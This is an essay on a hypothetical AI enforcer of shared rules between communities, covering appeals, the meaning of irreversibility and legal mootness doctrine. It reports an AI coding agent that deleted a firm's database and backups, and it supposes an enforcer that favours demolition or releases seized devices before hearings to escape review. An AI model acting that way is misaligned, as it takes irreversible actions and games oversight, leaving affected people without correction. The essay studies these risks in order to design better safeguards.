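# Irreversible Enforcement by an AI and the Right of Appeal

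## An AI that enforces shared rules, and what appeals are for

An appeal is a request that a tribunal review a decision and correct it if it was wrong. This assumes that the error can still be corrected when the appeal succeeds. That assumption may fail with an AI enforcer, meaning an AI system with authority to stop or undo breaches of shared rules by acting in the world. Such a system might demolish a factory before a court could open a file on the case. If the tribunal later finds that the factory was lawful, the ruling will come too late to save it.

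No such enforcer exists. Philosophers and AI researchers discuss one because of an idea about how very different communities might live side by side. They added the AI to this idea later.

### Many communities, few rules

The American philosopher Robert Nozick described a society of many communities under shared rules in the last part of *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), a book best known for defending a minimal state that does little more than protect people and their property. He begins with a thought experiment in which anyone can imagine a world and live in it, and everyone in that world can leave for another of their own imagining. A world in which one person exploited the rest would soon empty. The worlds that lasted would be those whose members could imagine nowhere better to go. Since real people can't create worlds by imagining them, Nozick proposes the closest workable alternative,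 a wide range of communities that people may join, leave and shape as they like, under a common structure he calls the framework. He finds it incredible that one society could be best for everyone, and asks the reader to picture Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra and the Buddha all living in the same utopia.

The framework gives communities wide freedom over their internal affairs. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that one may keep private property while another runs as a kibbutz. A community may also put a form of worship at the centre of public life while its neighbour stays secular. The framework's few prohibitions bar communities from invading or seizing one another and from holding members who want to leave.

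Even minimal shared rules need an enforcer, and Nozick gives that job to a central authority, which would prevent attacks, secure the right to leave, and adjudicate conflicts that communities cannot settle peacefully. He doubts that any set of principles is clear and complete enough to cover every case, so honest disputes about the rules will keep arising. He also declines to say how to control an authority strong enough for the job, having "nothing special to add" to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances. In his sketch, the same body enforces and judges, and he does not say who would hear a complaint against it.

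Writers on life after advanced AI have returned to the framework. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research institute Forethought, argues in *Viatopia* (2026) that people should stop trying to design an ideal society and aim for a good waystation, from which they could still reach an excellent future, whatever that turns out to be. Its provisional features include very low catastrophic risk, a wide variety of futures kept open, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. *Why Viatopia is Important* quotes another passage in which he describes a society where "many different moral points of view can flourish". In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) traces this idea to Nozick and argues that Nozick's "meta-utopia", a setting in which people can try out utopias, is arguably the closest thing to a consensus on what a good world after artificial general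 intelligence would look like. The literature behind that judgement comes from a few overlapping circles, including effective altruists and AI alignment researchers, so it provides little evidence of what anyone else wants.

These writers differ on how much the central authority should do. In an essay on an "archipelago" of small societies, summarised in *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, Scott Alexander imagines a world body called UniGov whose one task is to make every society respect the right to leave. Ramsahoye would also have the system contain cultures bent on expansion, and considers excluding or even eliminating them if containment fails. So enforcement can still be harsh when the list of rules is short. MacAskill's list has a similar tension, since destroying a suspect laboratory may lower catastrophic risk but also closes off whatever that laboratory would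 have led to.

### An AI as the enforcer

Much of the argument for giving this work to an AI comes from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), in which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider how long an institution run by AI could last. They argue first that digital storage, with error correction and spare copies in many places, could preserve a rule without loss, along with an artificial mind able to apply it to new situations. Second, AI systems could do all of the institution's work, with enough testing and supervision to keep them faithful to it. Third, if most of the world's economic and military powers set the institution up and gave it the means to defend itself, nobody could remove it. It could then pursue its aims for at least millions of years. One aim they mention is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

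They also suggest a motive, which is that rivals who do not trust each other to keep a bargain could jointly design AI systems that embody the compromise and arm them to enforce it. This is clearly attractive to communities that have little in common beyond a few rules.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that all this is feasible but say little about how likely it is, and they are less sure that AI systems can be kept faithful than that the rules can be stored. Even if everything works, an enforcer that is faithful to a rule can be wrong about the facts. It could preserve a ban on a pathogen intact for a thousand years and still mistake a vaccine strain for the pathogen. For high-stakes decisions, Finnveden and his coauthors propose consulting a freshly reset copy of the original system, briefing several copies in different ways, or taking a majority vote among many. These checks work well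 against drifting values and random error. They would do much less about bad evidence that every copy shares, and they do not by themselves give the accused community a hearing.

An AI that runs society under strict rules was among the physicist Max Tegmark's scenarios for the future, which Conn (2017) summarised in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. Two later proposals are more modest. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes computer chips that would themselves enforce internationally agreed rules about AI. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), a book on communities organised through blockchains, describes software observers that would monitor whether the parties to a treaty are keeping it, with enforcement starting if they are not. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, found no established literature on a limited governing role for a superintelligence,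 and treats such a role as a future possibility.

Delegation on a smaller scale is easier to foresee. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organisation, MacAskill says he expects AI decision makers with a lot of discretion to run a growing share of society. If he is right, the problem of irreversible wrong decisions will arise well before there is any world enforcer.

### Why a separate body judges

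Legal systems commonly separate the people who carry out enforcement from those who decide whether it was justified. An enforcer that reviews its own actions has a stake in the outcome and is likely to reason from the same evidence that convinced it the first time. If the enforcer is an AI, running the same model again on the same data may well reproduce the mistake. An enforcer can also widen its mandate one interpretation at a time if nobody else has the power to interpret it. A separate tribunal hears the other side, which often knows things about its own laboratory that no sensor detected.

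Nozick's theory supports the separation more than his sketch of a central authority does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, he held that everyone has a right to resist having unreliable or unfair procedures of justice imposed on them, and he objected even to procedures of unproven reliability. He used this principle to explain why a dominant protection agency, his forerunner of the state, may stop outsiders from punishing its clients. The principle seems to apply equally to the agency itself. Even if an AI enforcer's procedure is reliable, a community that cannot check how the AI reaches its verdicts has no proof of that reliability.

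Some designers of AI agent systems have copied this division of powers. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a judicial branch that interprets rules and settles disputes but leaves lawmaking and physical enforcement to others. Its appellate agents work from signed audit records, in what the proposal calls "Forensic Post-Mortems". Because these reviews happen after the fact, they may come too late to reverse the harm.

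A tribunal with no force of its own can help the losing party only if that party can reach it before the decision is enforced, or if the penalty can be reversed, as a fine can. Automated enforcement can remove the time between decision and enforcement. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes a checking system placed between an agent's decision and the machinery it controls. The system enforces rules "by causation rather than by convention", meaning that a forbidden command does not execute. Little is lost if the system is wrong about a building's controls, since someone can usually let the command through the next day. An enforcer that burns down a laboratory also works by causation, but a later ruling cannot undo the destruction.

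The difference in pace is already visible. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that in April 2026 an AI coding agent used a single command to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misreading of a routine task and records a 30-hour outage. This was an accident at a small company and did not involve enforcement, but it illustrates how quickly an agent with the right permissions can act on a mistake.

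In the year to 30 September 2025, US federal appeals decided on the merits took a median of 9.9 months (U.S. Courts, *Table B-4*, 2025). For appeals against administrative agencies, the median was 13.7 months (U.S. Courts, *Table B-4C*, 2025). Slow judges explain only part of the delay, because in the agency cases the two sides typically took six months just to file their written arguments. An AI tribunal could read those arguments in seconds, but people would still need time to learn what they are accused of, find witnesses and answer. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) complain that the law answers questions about AI agents "slowly, retrospectively", if at all, and want software to check legal rules at the moment of each act. That would catch some unlawful acts before they happened, but it would not give the accused a chance to dispute the facts.

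### Three cases

Three invented cases make the problem concrete.

The framework bans making a certain pathogen. The AI enforcer concludes from a community's purchases and gene sequences that one of the community's laboratories is making it, and destroys the building and everything inside. The community appeals, saying the laboratory was working on a vaccine.

A community has built a device that the enforcer believes the framework forbids. The enforcer removes every working example and erases the designs so that nobody can build another. On appeal, the community argues that the ban never covered this kind of device.

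In the settlement case, the enforcer finds that a town has created a hazard, say by contaminating its own ground, and moves the whole population somewhere safer. The townspeople reply that the contamination was there before them or was never dangerous.

The losses differ in kind. In the laboratory case, the thing destroyed may also have been the best evidence of innocence. In the technology case, the loss is mostly knowledge, which a single surviving copy could restore. The settlement's land is still there, but its people, who had no choice about leaving, find it harder to go back each year as they find work and put their children into new schools. Nozick made a similar point about communities that change their character. Even when people are free to leave, it is a hard choice for someone who has put down roots and made friends.

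### Four jobs of an appeal

A successful appeal can correct the result, declare who was right, guide later decisions, and discipline the enforcer. When the penalty is a fine or a suspended licence, one ruling does all four, so there is little reason to distinguish them. When the enforcer has done something irreversible, an appeal can no longer correct the result, though it can still do the other three. An action is irreversible, roughly, if nobody with the power and duty to restore the earlier state can do so in time to matter.

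Most people who appeal want the result corrected, which means getting back the laboratory, the device or the town. Irreversible action makes this impossible. The tribunal can order payment, but only as a substitute for what was lost.

A declaration of innocence keeps more of its value. Neighbours who believe that a community was brewing a banned pathogen may refuse to trade with it or let its people in, so a finding of innocence helps even after the laboratory has been destroyed. But the finding needs evidence, and the fire destroyed the freezers and notebooks. Apart from witnesses, the tribunal has mainly the enforcer's own record. It can use signed audit logs to confirm that nobody altered that record, but not to learn what was in a freezer that nobody opened. Rost argues more generally that checks that are independent in human institutions start to fail together when the governing system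 is far more capable than the people it governs, because each relies on the same capacity for oversight. A tribunal that relied entirely on the enforcer's sensors for evidence would be a clear example.

After irreversible enforcement, an appeal gives the most guidance when the dispute was about what a rule means. If the tribunal holds that the ban covers only devices above a certain power, every other community with a smaller device is safer from then on, though the first community never gets its own back. A ruling that one laboratory held a vaccine gives other communities much less guidance. Somebody also has to bring the case, and a community with nothing to recover would be spending money and effort largely for the benefit of strangers. Some will do it, but probably fewer than would fight to save a standing building, and the tribunal would then hear least about the enforcer's gravest mistakes.

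Discipline is the hardest of the four to judge, because it works on human officials partly through their careers and reputations. An AI enforcer has neither, though its designers could arrange for an adverse finding to lead to retraining, narrower powers or shutdown. Rost wants the people governed by such a system to have a technical guarantee that they can correct it or shut it down, and considers a legal power alone insufficient. The people who deploy the system can also face pressure. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions have made such harm foreseeable, so a deployer can no longer plead that the particular agent was unpredictable. Both forms of discipline could still operate after the laboratory is gone.

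An AI enforcer's incentives would depend on how its designers count mistakes. If they grade it by how often a tribunal reverses its actions, demolishing a building would be safer for its score than sealing one, because no tribunal can reverse a demolition. Training on that score would push the system towards the measures that do the most damage when they are wrong. A better score would count every finding of error, even when no remedy remained. The tribunal would then have to hear cases in which it could no longer grant the winner a remedy, and courts are often unwilling to do so.

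## What makes an action irreversible

Whether someone can undo an AI enforcer's action depends only partly on what is physically possible. It also depends on who kept records, who has the authority to act, and what other people have done since.

### Three conditions for restoration

People who build AI agents have had to think in detail about which actions can be undone, because an agent with access to files and databases can do damage in seconds. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or system undoing the action must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

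Meeting one condition does not guarantee the others. After an agent publishes a customer's private details on a firm's website, the firm may have a perfect record of what the site displayed before, but strangers have already read the details. Builders also seem to give far more attention to records than to repair. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly described traces for monitoring what an agent does, 2 recovery, and 1 a way to challenge the agent's action. The gap is very wide, though the sample was not random and some builders may have recovery tools they don't write about.

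The conditions need adjusting to fit an AI enforcer. A wronged community doesn't mind whether the enforcer can undo the damage alone, as long as somebody will. Whoever undoes it needs both the power and the duty to do so. A neighbour with a copy of the confiscated designs could help but has no duty to, and may refuse. An enforcer that has incinerated a unique cell culture can't return it, even under orders.

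The condition about outsiders is too strict for most things other than information. Nobody can make readers forget a secret, but a tribunal can give back a house that the enforcer emptied, even after another family has moved in, by evicting that family. Waghmare and Sufi produced a small version of this conflict in their experiments. When another person had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased that person's work. Merging the two sets of changes worked when they were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped, as two families' claims to one house do.

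With these adjustments, the conditions lead back to the rough definition that an action is irreversible if nobody with both the power and the duty to undo it can do so in time to matter to the people affected.

### Time, cost and description

Environmental scientists often use the word "irreversible" but seldom define it. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 91 articles that made substantive use of the concept and found that only about a quarter defined it. The paper separates categorical irreversibility, such as extinction, from relative irreversibility, where a return is possible but takes longer than some period of interest.

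The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, has defined irreversibility in two ways. The older definition compares the time natural recovery takes with the time the damage took. The newer one compares recovery time with whatever period is of interest, which suits enforcement better. If a fire burns for an hour and the repairs take a week, the loss would seem irreversible under the older definition, although the owners may hardly notice the delay. But the period of interest depends on who is affected. If a vaccine laboratory reopens after three years, it has recovered as far as its staff are concerned, but too late for patients in the epidemic it was working on.

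In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests that irreversibility may be a continuum, since people can often restore damaged land if they spend enough. The practical question is then how much restoration would cost. This invites abuse, because whoever has to pay would like to say the price is too high. Buhr and colleagues note that calling an ecosystem's change irreversible can amount to a decision that reversing it would cost too much. The people who fund an AI enforcer could likewise make a wrong irreversible by declining to pay to reverse it. The tribunal should therefore set the cost limit itself, based on the importance of what the community lost.

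One objection is that every act is irreversible because time passes. Sunstein gives the example of a man who plays tennis when he could have been working and never gets the afternoon back. If we describe any act narrowly enough, nobody can undo it, and "irreversible" no longer distinguishes a demolition from a parking ticket. In *Irreversible loss*, the political philosopher Kai Spiekermann (2022) holds that a sensible conception of irreversibility can avoid this objection.

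One way to judge whether an action is irreversible is to distinguish the event from the state it produces. Nobody can undo the seizure of a farmer's tractor, but returning the tractor restores the state in which the farmer has one. If the farmer missed a week of ploughing, that is a separate loss, which money can usually compensate for.

Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks whether each only describes or also evaluates. In thermodynamics, almost every real process is irreversible, and there is nothing bad about that. The objection uses this sense, which helps explain its appeal. Economists call spending irreversible when the spender can't recover it, as with money spent on advertising. Doctors call an injury irreversible when no treatment will restore the lost function, and they don't ask whether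 a healed patient has the same cells as before. A tribunal needs something closer to the medical sense, which concerns whether a condition that matters to someone can be restored.

The tribunal still has to choose a description of what was lost. Waghmare and Sufi made a similar choice in software when they tested whether a database had returned to its earlier state. They compared its tables and rows and ignored the physical layout of the file. In a dispute over a laboratory, the enforcer will prefer a broad description ("the community had a laboratory"), which any laboratory would satisfy. The community may prefer one so detailed that no rebuilt laboratory could match it. A reasonable level of detail is the one at which the framework protected the community's interest. If the community was entitled to carry on its vaccine research, restoration has to include the strains and the data but can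 leave out the old furniture.

A loss may be irreversible and still not matter much. Sunstein gives the loss of wisdom teeth as an example. Spiekermann (2019) observes in *Irreversible Losses* that filling in a local pond might be just as irreversible as losing the Great Barrier Reef, but people worry much less about the pond. So a finding that an action is irreversible does not show that it was wrong, or even serious.

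### Four similar words

Lawyers and philosophers use several neighbouring terms, often interchangeably. They describe different things, and each can apply without the others.

| Word | Describes | Meaning | A case where only this word applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | An action | Nobody with the power and duty to restore the earlier state can do so in time | The enforcer slaughters an ordinary dairy herd, and the owner buys equally good cows with the compensation |
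| Irreparable | A harm | Neither restoration nor payment would make it good | The enforcer bans a community's public worship for a month, then lifts the ban |
| Irrevocable | A decision | Nobody has the authority to withdraw it | Nobody may cancel a fine, but the treasury may pay the same sum back |
| Irreplaceable | A thing | No substitute would fully make up for its loss | The enforcer locks a unique painting in a vault, then returns it undamaged |

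The enforcer can revoke the slaughter order the next morning, but that doesn't bring back the cows. The worship case depends on the distinction between states and events. The community regains its full freedom to worship, but few believers would say that a payment made up for the month they lost.

In *Irreplaceable Value*, the philosopher Gwen Bradford (2024) analyses what makes something irreplaceable. If the Mona Lisa burned, artists might in time produce enough great paintings to restore the total value in the world, but they would still not have fully replaced it. On her account, such a thing is good partly because of properties that nothing else could ever have. Its history is an obvious candidate. If a town hall were demolished and perfectly copied, the copy would not be the building where the townspeople's grandparents were married.

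In *The Concept of the Irreplaceable*, Martin (1979) argued that utilitarianism, which judges acts by the welfare they produce, can account for most appeals to irreplaceability but can't justify preserving things whose history makes them irreplaceable. If he is right, an AI enforcer built to maximise welfare would have no reason to prefer an old town hall to a copy.

In practice, people use "irreversible" more loosely than the table does. Sunstein suggests that people who call the loss of a species irreversible often mean that it is different in kind from anything measured in money, which is closer to irreplaceable. His later article, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2017), describes some losses as irreparable because nothing can restore the earlier position, because the available remedies are not enough, or because outsiders can never know whether they are enough. A tribunal will often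 face the last problem. It can order a payment for the town hall, but it has no good way to check that the payment was sufficient.

### Execution and prison

The dispute over capital punishment is a hard test for any definition of irreversibility. A familiar argument against execution is that courts make mistakes, so they should avoid penalties whose mistakes they cannot correct, at least where a similar penalty is available. On this view, a wrongful execution cannot be corrected and a wrongful prison sentence can, so courts should use prison. In 1984 the philosopher Michael Davis disputed this difference. *The Irrevocability of Capital Punishment* (Yost 2011) reconstructs his argument at length and then answers it. Davis and Yost both use "irrevocable" in a broader sense than the table's, to mean that nobody can put the penalty right.

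Davis distinguishes two ways of revoking a punishment. The first, absolute revocation, would return the person to exactly the condition they were in before. No court can do this for someone who has been executed, or for a released prisoner, who can't get back the years spent in prison. In this sense nearly every serious punishment is irrevocable, so opposing execution because it is irrevocable would also mean opposing prison.

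Substantial revocation means generous compensation. The state must either do all it can, provided that this is far from negligible, or do enough that the person would say the punishment had been worth it. A token payment after twenty years in prison would not qualify. The state can compensate for wrongful imprisonment in this way, and Davis argues that it can do so for wrongful execution too. People have interests that outlive them, which is why they buy life insurance, and a state can advance those interests after they die.

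To strengthen the case, Yost describes a father who works two factory jobs so that his daughter can afford college. He already has an incurable disease when the state executes him for a murder he did not commit. The state later announces his innocence everywhere and pays his daughter a million dollars. He would plausibly have taken that bargain. Since the abolitionist claims that execution is always irrevocable, one convincing example is enough to refute the claim.

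Philosophers disagree about whether the dead can benefit at all. George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg held that harming someone means thwarting their interests, so a neighbour who burns a dead philosopher's unread manuscripts harms the person the philosopher once was. Walter Glannon replied that a harm must change someone's body or mind, and nothing can change the body or mind of a person who no longer exists. Yost thinks each side assumes the definition of harm that its conclusion depends on. He leaves the question open and offers a reply that works even if Davis is right about compensating the dead.

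Yost replies that revoking a punishment takes more than compensation. If a state paid a wrongly convicted man but kept him in his cell, it would not have revoked his punishment. It must also stop the wrongful treatment, restore his legal status and give him back control over his life, so that he can act on his own aims. A court can clear a dead man's name and pay his family, but it can't return control to him. Yost ties this duty to the court's legitimacy. On many liberal theories, the state may coerce people only because coercion protects everyone's control over their own lives, so a court that takes this control away by mistake undermines its own authority until it restores that control.

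The man paid to stay in his cell seems to me decisive against treating compensation as revocation.

 

Yost's contrast is less sharp in practice, however. An innocent prisoner may die before anyone discovers the error, and then no court can return what they lost in prison either. Yost also accepts that long solitary confinement combined with torture can destroy a person's ability to direct their own life, so courts cannot fully remedy the harm to some people who are still alive.

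Davis thought the main difference between the penalties was how long a court has to discover a mistake and cancel the sentence. He concluded only that fallible people should, other things being equal, avoid the penalty that makes correction less likely. This conclusion withstands Yost's criticism and is easier to apply to an AI enforcer, because it requires comparing the available measures rather than proving that one of them can never be corrected. We still need Yost's account to determine what a correction must include.

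In *May We Execute Even the Worst Murderers* (Blog of the APA, 2024), Yost describes the principle of remedy, the duty of legal institutions to fix their mistakes, as simple and uncontroversial. It may apply more widely than its supporters want. Sudarshan argues in *The Irrevocability of Capital Punishment and Active Voluntary Euthanasia* that if irrevocability counts against execution, it counts equally against voluntary euthanasia, where nobody can correct a mistake either. A natural answer is that the patient chooses death and the prisoner does not. If that answer holds, part of the objection to irreversible enforcement is that someone else imposes it, and a community that dismantled its own laboratory could not make that objection.

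### The last smallpox stocks

Removing a technology raises a different difficulty, because the knowledge of how to make it may survive after every physical example is gone. Smallpox is the best-known example. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and the known stocks of the virus ended up in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. In 1996 its governing assembly recommended destroying them in June 1999, but it postponed the destruction that year and several times afterwards. Supporters of destruction feared an accident or a theft, while opponents wanted live virus for testing drugs and vaccines in case someone had kept an undeclared supply.

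Much of this debate treated destruction as final. In 2017 news came out that a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta had used synthetic DNA to make horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believed extinct in nature. The result strongly suggested that a capable laboratory could remake smallpox too.

On the definition above, destroying the stocks would leave the record intact, since scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence in the 1990s. Some laboratories would have the power to restore the virus, but none would have a duty to, and international rules restrict the work. The obstacle to correcting a mistaken destruction would therefore largely be getting permission. Whether the destruction is irreversible also depends on whether the thing destroyed is described as the virus or as the individual samples. The two collections contain samples from many different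 outbreaks, and any sample that nobody had fully sequenced would be lost permanently, even if a laboratory restored the virus.

Buhr and colleagues write that proposals to revive extinct species suggest irreversibility can depend, at least in theory, on human motives and technical progress. An action that is irreversible today may therefore become reversible later. But that possibility is little help to a community waiting for a remedy now, and a tribunal should not count on technology that does not yet exist.

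The horsepox result also weakens the case for destruction as a safety measure, because destroying something adds less safety if people can remake it. The enforcer may also miss some copies. In 2014, workers clearing a storeroom at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s. To remove a technology permanently, an enforcer would also have to eliminate the records and hidden copies, which a tribunal would need to correct a mistake.

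### Classifying the three cases

The destruction of the laboratory is only partly reversible. The building and most of the equipment can be replaced, but the strains and notebooks are lost for good unless copies exist elsewhere, along with any proof of the community's innocence they contained. Under Yost's test, it also matters that the community survives the fire, because a tribunal can still provide part of a remedy by clearing its name and returning control over its research, even if the original strains are gone.

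In the technology case, the enforcer tries to make its action irreversible by erasing the designs. Whether it succeeds depends on what survives. If engineers remember enough to rebuild the device, they may need only a ruling that lifts the ban, though rebuilding could take years. If the only surviving copy belongs to a neighbour, the community depends on that neighbour's goodwill until someone has the authority to demand the copy. If nothing survives, the community has to invent the device again, and by then it may be too late for the use it had planned.

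Moving the settlement can be reversed on the first day, but this gets harder with time. The move is likely to show what ecologists call hysteresis, where a change persists after its cause is gone and takes a larger change in the opposite direction to undo. Cancelling the removal order might be enough to bring most people home after a few months, but it would not be enough after ten years, because the town's school will have closed and some of the older residents will have died. If the enforcer has let other people settle there, the tribunal must also decide what happens to them.

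The settlement is also the case that can come closest to an execution. The former residents can still direct their own lives, and a tribunal can help them individually. But if they have scattered so widely that no community remains, the tribunal cannot return control of the town to anyone.

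## When an appeal becomes moot

An appeal is moot when no order the tribunal could make would give the winner any effective relief. An irreversible action doesn't always make an appeal moot, because the tribunal may still be able to help the people who appealed in some other way. If the enforcer burns down a laboratory, for example, the tribunal may be able to order payment for the building. An appeal against a reversible action can also become moot. Suppose the enforcer closes a community's harbour for a weekend to search for contraband and reopens it on Monday. If nobody lost money, the tribunal will have nothing to order by the time it hears the appeal.

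When a tribunal dismisses an appeal as moot, it doesn't decide who was right, so nobody will ever rule on whether the enforcer made a terrible mistake. A community that loses on the merits has at least had a tribunal consider its evidence.

The US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", which judges read as real disputes between parties with something at stake. The dispute must remain real until the last appeal is over. In the US Supreme Court's *Chafin v. Chafin* (2013), Chief Justice John Roberts restated the rule that a case is moot only if the court cannot give the winner "any effectual relief whatever". A concrete interest in the outcome, however small, is enough to prevent a case from becoming moot.

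### The tapes and the child

In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the US Supreme Court decided whether an appeal could continue after the government had obtained what it wanted. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, was investigating the tax returns of L. Ron Hubbard, the church's founder. It asked for two recordings of church officials talking to their lawyers, and a judge ordered the court clerk holding them to hand them over. The church appealed and asked for a stay, but did not get one. The IRS received copies while the appeal was pending, and the appeals court dismissed the case as moot.

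The Supreme Court unanimously set that dismissal aside. The justices accepted that nobody could make the agents forget what they had heard. But a court could still order the government to return or destroy its copies, which would end part of the intrusion on the church's privacy, and that partial remedy was enough to keep the appeal alive. The justices were more cautious about the church's request for an order forbidding the IRS to use what it had learned. The IRS might never use it, so such an order could arguably be an advisory opinion, a ruling on a question that may never affect anyone.

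In the Chafin case, Jeffrey Chafin, an American soldier, and Lynne Chafin, who is British, were fighting over where their young daughter should live. The Hague Convention on child abduction, a treaty, generally requires courts to return a wrongfully removed or retained child to the country where the child habitually lives, so that courts there can settle custody. In October 2011 a federal judge in Alabama found that the girl's home was Scotland and refused the father's request for a stay. The mother and daughter left the country within hours.

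The appeal court dismissed the father's appeal in a single paragraph, citing an earlier decision in which it had called itself "powerless" once a child was abroad. The first ruling still affected him. The judge went on to order him to pay more than $94,000 in costs, legal fees and travel expenses. An Alabama appeal court also relied partly on the finding about Scotland when it upheld the dismissal of his separate custody case.

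The Supreme Court unanimously held that the appeal was not moot. Lynne Chafin had argued that American courts had no legal power to order the girl's return. Roberts replied that this was a question for the merits, because a court has to hear a case before it can decide what remedy the law allows. Only a hopelessly implausible claim would be dismissed at the outset. She had also argued that Scotland would ignore any such order. Roberts replied that courts often decide cases without knowing whether the loser will comply, as when someone sues a bankrupt debtor or a foreign government. American judges still had authority over Lynne Chafin and could penalise her for disobeying, and "no law of physics" kept the child in Scotland. The order to pay $94,000 was another reason the appeal was not moot, because a court could cancel it whatever happened to the girl.

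An AI enforcer that had moved a town could argue, as the mother did, that the framework gives the tribunal no power to order a return, or that the tribunal lacks the force to carry one out. On Roberts's reasoning, neither argument would make the appeal moot. The townspeople would get a hearing, though possibly nothing more. Chafin's daughter had already been in Scotland for sixteen months when the Supreme Court ruled that his appeal could go ahead.

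Roberts was also worried about incentives. If a child's departure ended the appeal, judges would routinely grant stays, even in weak cases, to protect the right to be heard. More losing parents would then appeal (only about 15% did at the time), and winning parents would have a reason to leave quickly with the child. Similarly, if every demolition by an AI enforcer ended the appeal, a conscientious tribunal would want to delay every demolition, including justified ones. An enforcer with urgent work is therefore better off if appeals can continue after it acts.

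### Demolished houses

Courts are much quicker to find a case moot when a building has been demolished. The Ohio Court of Appeals' *Tillman v. Piqua Bd. of Zoning Appeals* (2023) concerned a house that a fire had badly damaged in May 2021. Eleven months later, the city of Piqua ordered the house demolished after finding that the owners, Jason and Bridgett Tillman, had made no substantive repairs. They contested the order without a lawyer, lost in the lower court because they hadn't filed a transcript, and appealed on 10 February 2023. They did not ask for a stay, and the city demolished the house twelve days after they appealed. The appeal judges applied a settled Ohio rule that a case is moot if nobody obtains a stay and the building is demolished while the case is pending.

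A Philadelphia owner did try to stop a demolition before it happened, in *Van v. City of Philadelphia* (Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania, 2025). A neighbour reported in March 2021 that the rear wall of Qianjiang Kuojin Van's rowhouse had collapsed, and by September 2022 Van still hadn't made the repairs the city had ordered. He won two short emergency orders halting the demolition, but after a hearing on 19 September a judge refused to keep it on hold. Van appealed without asking for a stay, and the city demolished the house within days. The appeal judges dismissed his case as moot on 30 October 2025, more than three years after the demolition. Van had complained that the city disregarded engineering reports in his favour. His lawyer had an engineer's report at the hearing but could not produce its author to testify, and no appeal judge weighed it.

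The two cases show that once a house is demolished, an appeal court may never check whether it was dangerous. They don't show that Ohio or Pennsylvania demolishes sound houses. Both cities had waited more than a year for repairs, and they may well have been right about the danger.

Van's appeal, unlike the Chafin appeal, became moot mainly because he hadn't asked for money, which a court could still have awarded. His petition sought only an order stopping the demolition, which had already happened. The lower court also hadn't charged him for the work or placed a claim on his land, so the judges had no bill to cancel. Van argued that he still faced fines, and that the ruling would distort the facts in any later dispute about them. The judges called that fear speculative, because a ruling on a temporary order does not bind later courts and he could defend himself afresh.

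The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, considers more than whether relief is physically possible. In *In re Citineighbors Coalition of Historic Carnegie Hill* (2004), neighbours challenged the city's approval of a new multi-storey building in a historic district of Manhattan. By the summer of 2003, the developers had finished the frame and the brick front and spent about $25.7 million. The judges considered how far the work had gone, whether the developers had built without authority or in bad faith, and whether the work could readily be undone without undue hardship. Above all, they considered whether the neighbours had sought an order to stop construction. The neighbours had not, partly because they couldn't afford the financial guarantee they expected a judge to demand. The court dismissed the appeal as moot.

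Some relief was possible, because a crew could have removed the top storeys, as the neighbours suggested. The New York judges in effect decided that this would be unfair to the people who had paid for the building. American bankruptcy judges take this concern further in a doctrine they call "equitable mootness". To prevent one kind of abuse, the New York court held that a race to finish the work cannot by itself make an appeal moot.

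Bad faith would be a poor test for an AI enforcer. An enforcer that destroys a laboratory within minutes may sincerely believe the danger is urgent, but the effect on the appeal is the same as if it had hurried to finish before the court could rule. The duty to seek an order also assumes there is time to seek one. Citineighbors' members had that time, since they had watched a building go up for a year. A tribunal that copied the New York rule should apply it only to communities that knew enforcement was coming and could have reached a judge.

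### Exceptions

American courts will sometimes decide a moot case if the dispute is likely to recur but always ends too quickly for review. Ohio and Pennsylvania courts may also decide moot questions of great public importance, and Pennsylvania courts may decide a moot case if a party would suffer without a decision. In Citineighbors, the New York court refused to apply the first exception because future objectors could protect themselves by promptly asking a judge to halt construction. Objectors could not do this if an AI carried out demolitions in seconds. Every demolition would be over before review could begin, so a tribunal would only have to ask whether it might happen again. Federal courts usually require a reasonable expectation that the same party will face the same treatment. A community that means to rebuild its laboratory could meet that condition, but one that has given up research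 probably could not.

Judges are also suspicious of a party that stops its conduct to end the case. In United States v. W. T. Grant Co. (1953), the government sued a man for sitting on the boards of competing companies, and he resigned from the seats in dispute. The Supreme Court held that the resignations did not by themselves make the case moot, since he could have taken the seats back once the court dismissed it. An AI enforcer could do the same without planning to deceive anyone. If its training penalised adverse rulings, it might learn to release seized devices shortly before each hearing. The owners would get their property back, but the enforcer could keep seizing similar devices under a reading of the ban that no tribunal had examined.

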